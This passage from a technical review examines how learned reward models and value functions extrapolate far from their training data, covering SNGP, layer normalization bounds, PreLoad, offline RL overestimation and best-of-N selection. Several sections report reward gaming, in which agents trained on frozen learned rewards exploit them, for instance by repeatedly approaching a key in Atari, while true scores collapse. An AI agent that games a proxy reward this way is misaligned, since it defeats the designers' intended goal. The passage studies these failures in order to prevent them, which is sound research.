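| SNGP | 96.0% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Ensemble | 94.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 96.7% | 92.0% | 83.8% | 81.9% |

Spectral normalization alone made no difference. The Gaussian process layer accounted for nearly all the improvement, and adding normalization to it changed the results by at most about one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. In theory, normalization would matter more if feature collapse were a serious problem in these networks, or if the normalization were strict enough to prevent it.

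SNGP beat the ordinary ensemble on house numbers while using a tenth as many networks. The ensemble did better on the harder comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images look alike.

Normalization mattered more in other tests. A language model that sorts chatbot requests into 150 services was tested on detecting requests that belong to none of them. With normal training, it ranked these correctly in 89.7% of comparisons. This rose to 94.1% with the Gaussian process layer and 96.9% with SNGP, while an ensemble reached 96.4%. In a much harder test on DNA from unknown species of bacteria, normal training scored 64.0%, SNGP 67.2% and the ensemble 67.1%.

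SNGP also takes little extra computation. In the 2020 experiments by Liu and colleagues, a prediction on CIFAR-10 took 3.9 milliseconds with the ordinary network, 6.3 with SNGP, 8.7 with DUQ and 38.1 with an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, DUQ was less accurate than SNGP (78.5% compared with 79.9%) and detected unfamiliar images slightly less well than the ordinary network did.

These unfamiliar inputs are all natural images, sentences or DNA sequences. None tests the theorem's case, in which an input moves farther and farther from the data.

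### Calibration under shift

Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking inputs well by uncertainty, but an agent that subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty also needs the size of that uncertainty to be right. Postels and colleagues tested methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, including SNGP and DUQ, on gradually shifted images. They concluded that such methods detect unfamiliar inputs well but are poorly calibrated under these shifts.

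SNGP did better in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 25.8 percentage points with normal training, 14.6 with an ensemble and 6.0 with SNGP. On corrupted ImageNet images, SNGP reduced the gap from 10.3 points to 4.5, about the same as an ensemble. Most of the improvement again came from the Gaussian process layer, which gave a gap of 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 when used alone.

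The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. A classifier can have a small average gap between confidence and accuracy even if its confidence does not reliably separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The kernel amplitude, which controls the size of the uncertainty, also comes from familiar data, so it may not suit shifted data.

Newer comparisons are inconclusive. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) place DUQ, DUE and a related method based on feature density in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little computation, but still treat ensembles as the gold standard. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods using one software library. In one test, they used each network's uncertainty to choose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to label in each of nine rounds. Networks with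 DUQ did almost as well as the ensembles. But on tabular data, no method did better than labeling the inputs where an ordinary network's top two classes had the closest scores. Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single dataset, because the ranking of methods may change considerably on another.

### When distance is the wrong measure

An output layer that measures distance needs a distance that reflects differences in meaning. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes few characters but reverses its meaning, while shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many values but leaves its content the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalization acts on the surface distance between inputs. They therefore also trained with altered copies of the images, so that the features would respond less to irrelevant changes. For SNGP on CIFAR-100, this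 raised the detection of house numbers from 84.6% to 87.0%.

Rocha and colleagues make a stronger objection with an experiment on the function

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

The training set had 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, within a quarter circle, and the test points were between 2.2 and 4 units away. The sine repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, so someone who knows this period can shift 56.3% of the test points back into the training range and read off the answer. A search over symbolic formulas found the exact function from the training data, and its error on the test points was about 10^−16.

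The answerable points lay an average of 1.16 units from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the unanswerable ones, so an agent that judges uncertainty by distance would treat the answerable points as more uncertain. Distance ranked an answerable point as more uncertain than an unanswerable one in 69% of comparisons, and disagreement among six networks did so in 67%. Rocha and colleagues conclude that being far from the data is different from being unanswerable, and that an uncertainty estimate added to a fitted network can't distinguish the two.

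They tested nearest-neighbour distance and ensembles, not SNGP or DUQ. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel should fail in the same way, because its variance depends on the distance between features and the kernel does not encode the period.

The ranking is backwards partly because of where the test region begins and ends. The answerable points form two bands, from about 2.7 to 3.3 and from 3.7 to 4 units from the origin. The unanswerable points start at the edge of the training data, so they are closer on average. If the test region covered many periods, the bands would alternate evenly, and distance would rank the points roughly at random. A random ranking is also useless, so this result would still support the main conclusion.

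But whether abstaining on the answerable points is a mistake depends on the model, because the data determine those answers only for a model that has found the right formula. The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on those points and 4.21 on the others, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. High uncertainty was therefore appropriate for these networks on all the distant points, and the fault was that their disagreement was only about a quarter as large as their error.

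A designer who knew the period could give the network x² + y² mapped onto a circle as its input, or choose a periodic kernel, and distance would then rank the points correctly. Designers of learned rewards usually lack this knowledge. In the vehicle example, the old slope holds up to speed 12, but a Gaussian process with a length scale of 4 still keeps the cautious agent at 10. The agent forgoes one point of reward but avoids the 176-point loss that the plain reward model would cause at speed 100.

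## Bounding the output

Capping the vehicle's predicted reward is the simplest way to keep it from reaching 53 at speed 100. Suppose the designer replaces every prediction above 10 with 10. The model reaches 10 at speed 14, so speeds 14 and 100 now tie for the highest reward, although their true rewards are 5 and −167. The agent no longer gains by driving faster than 14, but it still has no reason to avoid 100.

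The cap keeps the prediction from growing without limit, but it doesn't show when a prediction is unsupported by data. Showing that requires an output that differs between speed 9, where judges have made many comparisons, and speed 100, where they have made none. A Gaussian process provides both a bounded prediction and a measure of uncertainty, because far from the data its mean returns to a fixed level and its variance rises. Many other methods provide only one of the two.

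### Caps and saturating heads

Instead of a hard cap, a designer can use a head (the last part of the network, which turns features into a reward) that flattens out gradually. One option is to pass the reward through 10·tanh(R/10), which never exceeds 10:

| Speed | Plain reward | Capped at 10 | 10·tanh(R/10) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 5 |
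| 20 | 13 | 10 | 8.6 | −7 |
| 100 | 53 | 10 | 9.9995 | −167 |

The tanh head preserves the order of the rewards without creating ties, so the agent still prefers the highest speed it can reach.

A cap on the reward does help if a penalty also keeps the agent close to its original behaviour. The vehicle originally drove at speed 30 in one run in 1,000 and at speed 9 in the rest. Training with a penalty of β = 1 and no cap raised the share of runs at speed 30 to 97%, with an average true reward of −26.08. With a cap at 10, the odds of a run at speed 30 rose by a factor of only exp(2.5), or about 12, which raised their share to 1.2% and gave an average true reward of 7.08. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the factor was about 270,000, and 99.6% of runs ended up at speed 30 despite the cap.

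A small penalty on speed can break the tie. If the designer subtracts 0.3 points per unit of speed to account for fuel, the agent with the capped reward stops at 14. With a cap at 8, the highest reward in the data, it stops at 10. This works because fuel use happens to rise with speed. An unfamiliar manoeuvre that uses no fuel could still tie with the best familiar behaviour.

Caps can also distort an ensemble's uncertainty estimate. The five reward models with slopes from 0.2 to 0.8 disagree more as speed increases. If the designer caps each model at 10, all five predict exactly 10 from speed 26 upwards. Their disagreement is then zero, so the lower confidence bound is 10, compared with 6.4 at speed 10. A cautious agent would therefore choose a speed of 26 or more. If the designer instead caps only the average and keeps the disagreement of the uncapped models, the bound with k = 2 peaks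 at speed 14 and then falls.

### One layer normalization

Layer normalization limits values inside the network. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each activation and divides the results by the activations' standard deviation. Activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do activations of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000. With d activations, the normalized vector always has length √d (unless all the activations are equal), so here its length is 2.

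For example, let the first layer of a speed reward compute x, −x, 10 and −10. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((x² + 100)/2). If the reward is 8 times the first normalized activation, then

R_n(x) = 8·√2·x / √(x² + 100)

Between speeds 0 and 10, this function stays within 0.3 points of the original reward, so both would fit the training data almost equally well. Above 10 it flattens out, with a reward of 10.1 at speed 20 and 11.3 at speed 100, and it never exceeds 11.32. But it keeps rising with speed, so the agent still drives at 100.

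Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove such a bound for trained networks of infinite width. Like Xu and colleagues, they use the neural tangent kernel K. After training to convergence on a squared loss, the network's output averaged over random starting weights is again a sum of terms c_i·K(x, x_i), one for each training input x_i.

In a fully connected ReLU network without normalization, K(x, x_i) grows in proportion to the size of x in any direction that forms an acute angle with x_i. Ziomek and colleagues show that for some training sets these terms don't cancel, so the output is unbounded. Their proof uses training inputs that all form acute angles with one another. This condition rarely holds for random high-dimensional inputs, because most pairs of such inputs are nearly perpendicular.

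With one layer normalization anywhere in the network, K(x, x) stays below a constant C for every x. Multiplying a distant input by 1,000 multiplies the activations before the normalization by about 1,000, and the normalization divides this factor out, so the layers after it receive activations of the usual size. A small change to a weight before the normalization now moves the activations 1,000 times as much, but the normalization also divides this change by 1,000. The effect on the output is therefore about the same as for the original input.

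The rest follows from the definition of K as an inner product of two gradients. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so K(x, x_i) is also at most C in size. The output is then at most

C·(|c_1| + … + |c_n|)

which doesn't depend on x. The coefficients come from inverting the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix and y_max is the largest label in absolute value, the standard inequalities give

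|f(x)| ≤ C·n·y_max / λ_min

The paper prints a different formula, with C, y_max and λ_min all under a square root. This can't be right, because multiplying every label by 100 multiplies the output by 100 but the printed bound by only 10, so for large enough labels the output would exceed the bound. Correcting the formula changes the size of the bound, but the output is still bounded.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose there are two training inputs, the kernel value of each with itself is C, and the kernel value between them is 0.99·C. Then λ_min is 0.01·C and the bound is 200 times the largest label. For a largest reward of 8, the bound is 1,600, which the plain speed reward doesn't reach until a speed of about 3,200. Ziomek and colleagues note that they derived the bound for the worst case and it may not be tight for typical data.

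The theorem also requires that the matrix of kernel values have no zero eigenvalue. Its result concerns the average over starting weights, so an individual network can deviate from it. The main version covers fully connected networks with activation functions such as ReLU and leaky ReLU. An appendix extends it to GELU and similar functions, and to other architectures, including attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization.

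The proof depends on gradient descent. Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound holds for all networks with layer normalization that fit the data perfectly. They add two activations with very large, opposite values, so that the standard deviation hardly depends on the input. The normalization then divides by a nearly constant number, and the next layer undoes this by multiplying by the same number. In the speed example, we can replace 10 and −10 with 1,000 and −1,000 and raise the output weight so that the reward at speed 10 is still 8. The reward at speed 100 is then about 80, and the limit is 800. Each such network has a limit, but we can make it as high as we like by increasing the constant.

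### Tests of stable extrapolation

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Without normalization, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. With normalization before the first hidden layer, the last one or both, the outputs soon levelled off, and the placement of the normalization made little difference. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, which the networks without normalization extended correctly. The researchers acknowledge that stable extrapolation isn't always correct.

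They then used data on 45,730 proteins to predict a measure of structural similarity from nine physical and chemical properties. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the researchers tested the models both on other proteins of that size and on larger ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for:

| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
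|---|---|---|
| Network without normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Normalization before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalization before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalization before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The ordinary network made more extreme predictions for large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because it adds up the outputs of many decision trees and each tree returns one of a finite set of values. But it did worst on the larger proteins, so a bound alone doesn't guarantee good predictions there.

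In a third test, networks learned to estimate people's ages from photographs of four ethnic groups, then estimated the ages of people outside those groups. On the new group, R² was 0.47 with normalization before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalization before every hidden layer. The network without normalization did worst on the new group, though all the networks performed about equally well on the original four.

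### The bound for language reward models

Most reward models for chatbots end with a layer that computes

r = w·h + b

Here h is the vector of d features for the last token, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. This is the default design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and the standard one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses the same formula and keeps the language model's final normalization before the head. Llama and Qwen models use a variant of layer normalization that divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean, but its output also has length √d.

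An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

r = b + ‖w‖·√d·cos(angle between w and h)

and the reward always lies within ‖w‖·√d of b. If the normalization also rescales each feature by a learned factor, we can multiply that factor into w. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Nadaf studied, has d = 4,096, so √d is 64. If the weights in w have a typical size of 0.02, a common scale for random starting weights, ‖w‖ is 1.28 and the reward lies within 82 points of b.

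*CRISP* (2026) puts a linear head on two Qwen3 models and describes the resulting score as unbounded. The head itself has no limit, but the score is bounded if the features pass through the final normalization before reaching the head. Only the final normalization is certain to act on everything that reaches the head, because skip connections carry activations past the normalization inside each transformer block.

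Other heads behave differently:

- *BaseReward* (2025) found that two layers with the smooth SiLU activation work better than one linear layer. With normalized features, such a head still has a limit, because SiLU never makes a number larger in absolute value.
- *SoliReward* (2025) describes video reward models that use the probability or logit of the word "yes" as the score. A probability can't exceed 1, so good and excellent videos may get almost the same score.
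- *IntelliAsk* (2026) has a separate head for each quality it judges. Each head picks a class, and the score is the sum of the class labels, so every answer in the top class on all qualities gets the same score.
- *Masked IRL* (2025) computes a robot's reward from its state with a four-layer network. If a network like this uses ReLU and has no normalization, its reward can grow without limit, as the ray lemma describes.

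The unbounded case therefore mostly concerns networks that take raw measurements, such as speeds or forces, as input. A chatbot's reward model takes text made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be multiplied by 1,000 as a measurement can. But an answer can get longer, and a reward that rises steadily with length can do a lot of damage long before it reaches the bound.

Nadaf lists length bias among the known failures of reward models. Suppose a reward rises by 1 point for every 100 words, and judges have only compared answers of up to 500 words. A 3,000-word answer then gets 25 points more than a 500-word one, even if the extra words are useless. In Nadaf's tests on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, the Skywork model's average reward gap was 4.5 points on pairs that tested correctness and 9.4 on pairs that tested safety. At 1 point per 100 words, 450 extra words would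 offset the 4.5-point gap.

Under a bound of 82, the reward can rise by 25 points if h starts perpendicular to w and turns only about 18 degrees towards it. Over that range, the cosine of the angle between them changes almost linearly with the angle, so if h turned at a steady rate as the answer got longer, the reward would follow a straight line to within 2%. A developer who tested answers of up to 3,000 words would see no sign of the bound.

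### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization also bounds a classifier's logits, which keeps its confidence from approaching 1. Batch normalization doesn't bound them, because it rescales activations using statistics from the training data, and a distant input can still produce very large activations.

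But a bounded logit can still be large enough to make the classifier nearly certain. With 500 normalized features and two classes whose weight vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the gap between the logits can reach about 22. The classifier's confidence is then within 2 × 10^−10 of 1.

Their own method, PreLoad, lets the logits grow and adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs whose logit grows faster. If G_1 to G_d are the activations in the last hidden layer, the extra logit is

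u_1·G_1² + … + u_d·G_d² + b

The weights u_1 to u_d are always positive. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the activations themselves.

For the fruit classifier, we can use the weight w in kilograms as the only activation and add the class "neither" with the logit 0.5w² − 3. At 1 kg this logit is −2.5, and the probability of melon falls only slightly, from 95.3% to 94.9%. For the 30 kg suitcase, the melon logit is 119 and the "neither" logit is 447, so the classifier answers "neither". But at 5 kg it still predicts melon with a probability of 99.99%, because "neither" doesn't overtake melon until 8.5 kg. With the logit 2w² − 4, "neither" would overtake melon at 2.6 kg.

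By the ray lemma, the ordinary logits of a ReLU network grow at most linearly with the distance t. If at least one activation has a nonzero slope, its square grows like t². No other square can cancel that growth because every coefficient u is positive, so the probability of the extra class tends to 1. This limit holds for almost every direction if no outer region gives two activations identical slopes.

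A second theorem covers any kind of network and makes a weaker claim, that no original class's probability can tend to 1.

Both the squares and the positive weights are necessary. An ordinary "none of these" class has a linear logit like every other class, so in some directions another class's logit has a larger slope and eventually exceeds it.

PreLoad learns the weights u from a second set of images, labeled as the extra class during training. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images for this set. They tested the networks on noise images multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, normally trained networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the noise, while PreLoad accepted none on any of the five datasets. They also tested noise images moved a distance of 10,000 in random directions, and PreLoad again accepted none. A network with an ordinary "none"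 class rejected all the multiplied noise on MNIST but accepted 99.9% of the noise moved in random directions.

They also tested six sets of inputs within the normal pixel range, four of real images and two of noise. The table gives the average percentage accepted:

| Training data | Normal training | Ordinary "none" class | Outlier Exposure | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
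| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 2.2% | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 60.2% | 25.9% |

Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give uniform predictions on the extra images, much as CEDA does on noise. The ordinary "none" class did about as well as PreLoad here, so the improvement on realistic images comes mainly from training an extra class on additional images. PreLoad's squared terms matter for very distant inputs.

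The averages also include a case where PreLoad did not help. The CIFAR-100 network with PreLoad accepted 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images, about the same as the 79.2% with normal training.

Rashid and colleagues tested only classifiers, but a reward could use the same idea by subtracting a multiple of the squared activations. In the speed example,

R(x) − 0.02·x²

peaks at speed 12.5, where the true reward is 8, and falls to −147 at speed 100. It also lowers the reward at the familiar speed 10 from 8 to 6. With a coefficient of 0.002, the peak moves to speed 125, so a vehicle with a top speed of 100 would still drive as fast as it can. To choose between the two coefficients, the designer needs examples of speeds that are too high, just as PreLoad needs images from outside its classes.

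## What tests on learned rewards and value functions show

When developers train agents on learned rewards, the predicted reward sometimes rises while true performance drops sharply, as it does for the vehicle at high speeds. Extreme inputs are one possible cause, but a reward model can also fail close to its training data if it has learned a misleading cue. Few experiments separate the two causes.

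### Agents trained on a frozen reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games with rewards learned mostly from comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the game score judged the clips, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, and the judge kept comparing new clips while the agent trained.

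They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents with continued feedback in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games, one run each, show the predicted reward rising while the game score drops sharply. Leike and colleagues use these curves as their example of reward gaming.

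The reward model had leaky ReLU units and batch normalization, which after training only rescales and shifts its inputs, so the model computed a piecewise-linear function and the ray lemma applies to it. But the model's inputs were screen images with a limited range of pixel values, which an agent can't scale up. A high total reward also doesn't require an extreme prediction at any step, because the agent can collect a modest reward repeatedly.

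Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failure to the timing of the predicted rewards. The learned reward generally matched the true one well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. For example, the model might reward approaching a key instead of picking it up. In ordinary play this hardly matters, because the agent approaches each key once and takes it. But an agent that maximises the predicted reward could repeatedly walk up to the key and back away.

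This explanation doesn't require any unfamiliar images. But walking back and forth is an unusual way to play, and a new agent may visit situations that are missing from the clips. Ibarz and colleagues didn't measure whether the exploited clips differed more from the training clips than other clips did, so their results fit both explanations.

With continued feedback, the experiments showed no lasting exploitation, only temporary drops in the score, because the judge could mark exploits as bad once they became common. This result doesn't show whether the reward model's errors came from a misleading cue or from missing data, since continued feedback corrects both.

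In the few runs with human judges, some reward errors came from the judges and affected behaviour they had compared. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

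Comparisons can also leave the size of a reward undetermined. A judge who always picks the higher score labels 10 against 11 the same way as 10 against 100. The model can learn to tell these cases apart only if it also sees comparisons with scores in between. For the vehicle, such a judge's labels would show that faster is better but not by how much, so even within the range of the data, the slope of the learned reward would depend on training settings such as weight decay.

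### Learned rewards that follow the wrong cue

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied rewards fitted directly to the true reward, so no judge could introduce errors. In their simplest test, an agent moves through an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise.

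The network matched the true reward closely on this task, but it had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere, and 1 if not. In the training data the two rules agree, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. The researchers then made transitions by hand to tell the rules apart:

| Transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
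| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | large negative number |

The result in the last row looks like extrapolation. The training data contains images with no visible goal (reward 1) and images with one (reward 0). A straight line through these two points gives 1 − n for n visible goals, or −9 for ten. The measured outputs fit that line only loosely. With two visible goals, the output was just slightly negative, while the line gives −1.

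Both explanations are needed because the misleading cue explains why the output depends on the number of visible goals, while the continued trend explains why the output becomes so large. A network that had learned to check whether the agent covers a goal would have been right in every row.

When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners and trained agents on the learned reward, the agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, despite the learned reward's wrong values. Standing on a goal still gave a higher reward than standing anywhere else, and only the order of the rewards mattered. They point out that the learned reward could fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would then head for that object.

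They also trained reward models on Breakout and Seaquest. The Seaquest model mostly looked at the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step later, so that model had to watch the ball. When the researchers hid the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. The table gives the average true score of agents trained with and without the display:

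| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the display cut the Seaquest score by 24% for agents trained on the learned reward and by 47% for agents trained on the true reward. Depriving the reward model of its main cue therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the agents' scores any further. But there is only one average per setting, so chance could explain part of the difference.

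These changes are small in pixel distance, because the score display takes up a small part of the screen and an extra goal changes one square of the grid. The errors therefore occur close to the training images, and a misleading cue explains them better than distance from the training data does. Ibarz and colleagues had already blacked out the score in their own experiments so that the reward model couldn't use it.

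### Values of actions missing from the data

A value function predicts the total reward an agent will collect after taking a given action, with later rewards counting less by a factor γ per step. Developers often train it on its own predictions. The target for an action is

reward + γ·(highest predicted value of any action in the next situation)

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try actions out. Some actions never occur in the log, so their predicted values are guesses, but the maximum over actions still includes them.

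The vehicle shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every logged step has speed 10 and a reward of 8, and γ is 0.9. Driving at speed 10 forever is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. Let the value function be w·x, where x is the speed, and let the top speed be 20. The highest predicted value is then always at speed 20, and each round of training sets

10·w_new = 8 + 0.9·20·w_old

Starting from w = 0, the predicted value of speed 10 goes from 8 to 22, 48 and 95, and reaches about 3,560 after ten rounds. Each increase is 1.8 times the previous one. With a top speed of 11, the predictions converge, but to 800, ten times the correct value. With a learned reward, each prediction contains one extrapolation error. Training a value function this way also puts that error into the targets for the next round.

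In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) measured such overestimation in offline agents on Atari games. Each trained agent played 100 episodes, and they compared its predicted values with its actual returns and averaged the squares of the overestimates. Double DQN, a standard method, overestimated severely, and more so with less data. It was designed to correct another source of overestimation, the tendency of a maximum over noisy estimates to be too high. They conclude that actions missing from the data are the larger problem.

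Another test, on a navigation task in DeepMind Lab, compared a log made by an expert agent with one in which a quarter of the actions were random. Three of the five offline methods did better on the noisier log, and the other two did about as well on both. The random actions helped because the log then contained more of the available actions.

This experiment is better evidence about the effect of missing data than the others, because the researchers changed the data and saw the results change. It doesn't test the effect of distance from the data, because Atari actions are button presses and no button is farther from the data than another. An action that never occurs in some situation is more like the vehicle's horn, whose weight the data left undetermined, than like a speed of 100. In the vehicle calculation, the error grows as the speed moves farther from the data, because doubling the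 speed doubles the prediction.

### Keeping missing actions from looking good

The remedy of Gulcehre and colleagues has two parts. In behavior value estimation, the training target uses the value of the action that the log contains next, instead of the highest value of any action. For the vehicle, this means

10·w_new = 8 + 0.9·10·w_old

which converges to w = 8 and the correct value of 80. The function w·x still predicts 160 at speed 20, so an agent that picks the best-looking action after training drives at 20. The method makes the extrapolation error once, when the agent acts, and doesn't multiply it during training.

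To deal with the remaining error, the researchers add a ranking penalty. At each logged situation s with logged action a, it adds

max(Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) + ν, 0)²

for every other action a′. Here Q is the value function and ν is a small margin, 0.05 on Atari. The penalty is zero only if the logged action beats all the others by the margin. Logged actions aren't always good, so the method gives more weight to situations with high subsequent returns.

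On 37 Atari games not used for tuning, behavior value estimation combined with the ranking penalty had a higher median score than all the other offline methods compared. When the researchers tested the two parts separately on nine other games, the ranking penalty improved scores the most, and behavior value estimation greatly reduced overestimation at every dataset size. With Double DQN's usual targets, the penalty reduced overestimation less and stopped working well when data was scarce.

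The penalty compares the logged action with each alternative, which is practical when the actions are a list of buttons. Speeds are continuous, so the designer would have to choose which ones to compare. The penalty also constrains only the order of the values, so all of them could still be too high by the same amount.

A designer can also add artificial examples at values that no vehicle can reach, such as a reward of 0 at speed 200. If the learned reward is linear between speeds 10 and 200, it falls by about 0.04 per unit of speed, and the agent stays at 10. But a reward that keeps rising until speed 60 and then falls would fit the examples at 10 and 200 equally well. As with the coefficients in the earlier bounds, artificial examples only help if the network bends in the right place.

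Layer normalization could stop the feedback loop in another way. Consider the layer that computes x, −x, 10 and −10, without normalization, when training changes only the output weights, starting from zero. Correcting the prediction at speed 10 then moves the prediction at speed 20 by 1.5 times as much. This ratio is the inner product of the two activation vectors divided by the squared length of the first, or 600/400. Since 0.9·1.5 = 1.35 is greater than 1, the values grow without limit.

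After normalization, both vectors have length 2, and the ratio is the cosine of the angle between them, about 0.95. No other speed can then get a higher value than speed 10, and the prediction settles at the correct 80. This calculation covers one training example. With several, corrections at different speeds can add up at a speed that isn't in the log, so normalization wouldn't guarantee the same result.

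### A penalty on unusual responses

A simple way to maximise a reward is to have a language model write N responses and choose the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good response, but also the chance of finding one that the reward model overrates.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with a small Llama model on maths and reasoning problems, where they could check the answers. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell. They propose subtracting a measure of how unusual a response is:

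R − λ·‖P − T‖²

T is the vector of features inside the reward model, and P is the output of a small network trained to predict those features on ordinary responses. The small network should predict poorly on responses unlike the ones it has seen. They trained it on responses that the same Llama model wrote for problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives accuracy with N = 512, and the best accuracy at any N in brackets:

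| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty only | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two other sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward and picking the response whose features the small network predicted most accurately. When N was large, using the reward model on those sets made results worse.

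The results support the idea that the overrated responses were unusual. The choice of features also mattered. When the small network had to predict the features of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, whatever the weight of the penalty. Distance in a feature space unrelated to the reward is a poor predictor of the reward's errors.

The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. The penalty favours responses that Llama tends to write, and on maths problems typical answers may be right more often than unusual ones, even if the reward model is no less accurate on unusual ones. The reward model's training data also didn't come from Llama, so the penalty measures distance from what Llama typically writes, which is only a proxy for distance from that training data.

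If P and T were ReLU networks without normalization, and their slopes differed in at least one feature, the squared error would eventually outgrow any linear reward, like the squared activations in PreLoad.

The same holds for an ensemble if the agent subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. For the five reward models with slopes from 0.2 to 0.8, the variance above speed 6 is 0.04·(x − 6)². Subtracting it once from the mean reward gives a score that peaks at speed 12.25, where the true reward is 8.5, and falls to about −300 at speed 100. When the agent subtracted the standard deviation with k = 2, it drove at 100. But the peak moves to higher speeds as the members disagree less. If 100 comparisons reduce the standard deviation of the slope to 0.08, the score peaks at about 45, and the agent loses control again.

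### A preference model with an SNGP head

At least one group has put a distance-aware head on a reward model. Liu and colleagues' SNGP method puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's features. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined SNGP with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their model reads a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference between the responses' rewards. They trained it on 6,766 response pairs from a human preference dataset.

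The method uses pairs because a reward learned from comparisons includes an arbitrary constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. With an ensemble, the designer would have to align the members separately for each prompt. Predicting the difference in reward within each pair avoids this problem.

The SNGP head has 4,096 random features and gives a raw difference g, which the model divides by

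u = √(1 + 10·v)

where v is the variance of the Gaussian process layer, so the prediction shrinks towards 0 (no preference) for uncertain pairs. Spectral normalization applies only to the linear layer in the last of the model's transformer blocks, with a limit of 1. The guarantee against feature collapse requires a limit below 1 in every block, so it doesn't hold here. Whether u reflects distance depends on what the earlier layers happen to preserve.

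Accuracy fell only slightly. The model got 87.3% of the pairs in RewardBench right, compared with 87.7% for the same model with an ordinary linear head. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, it got 68.0% right, compared with 68.7% for the linear head.

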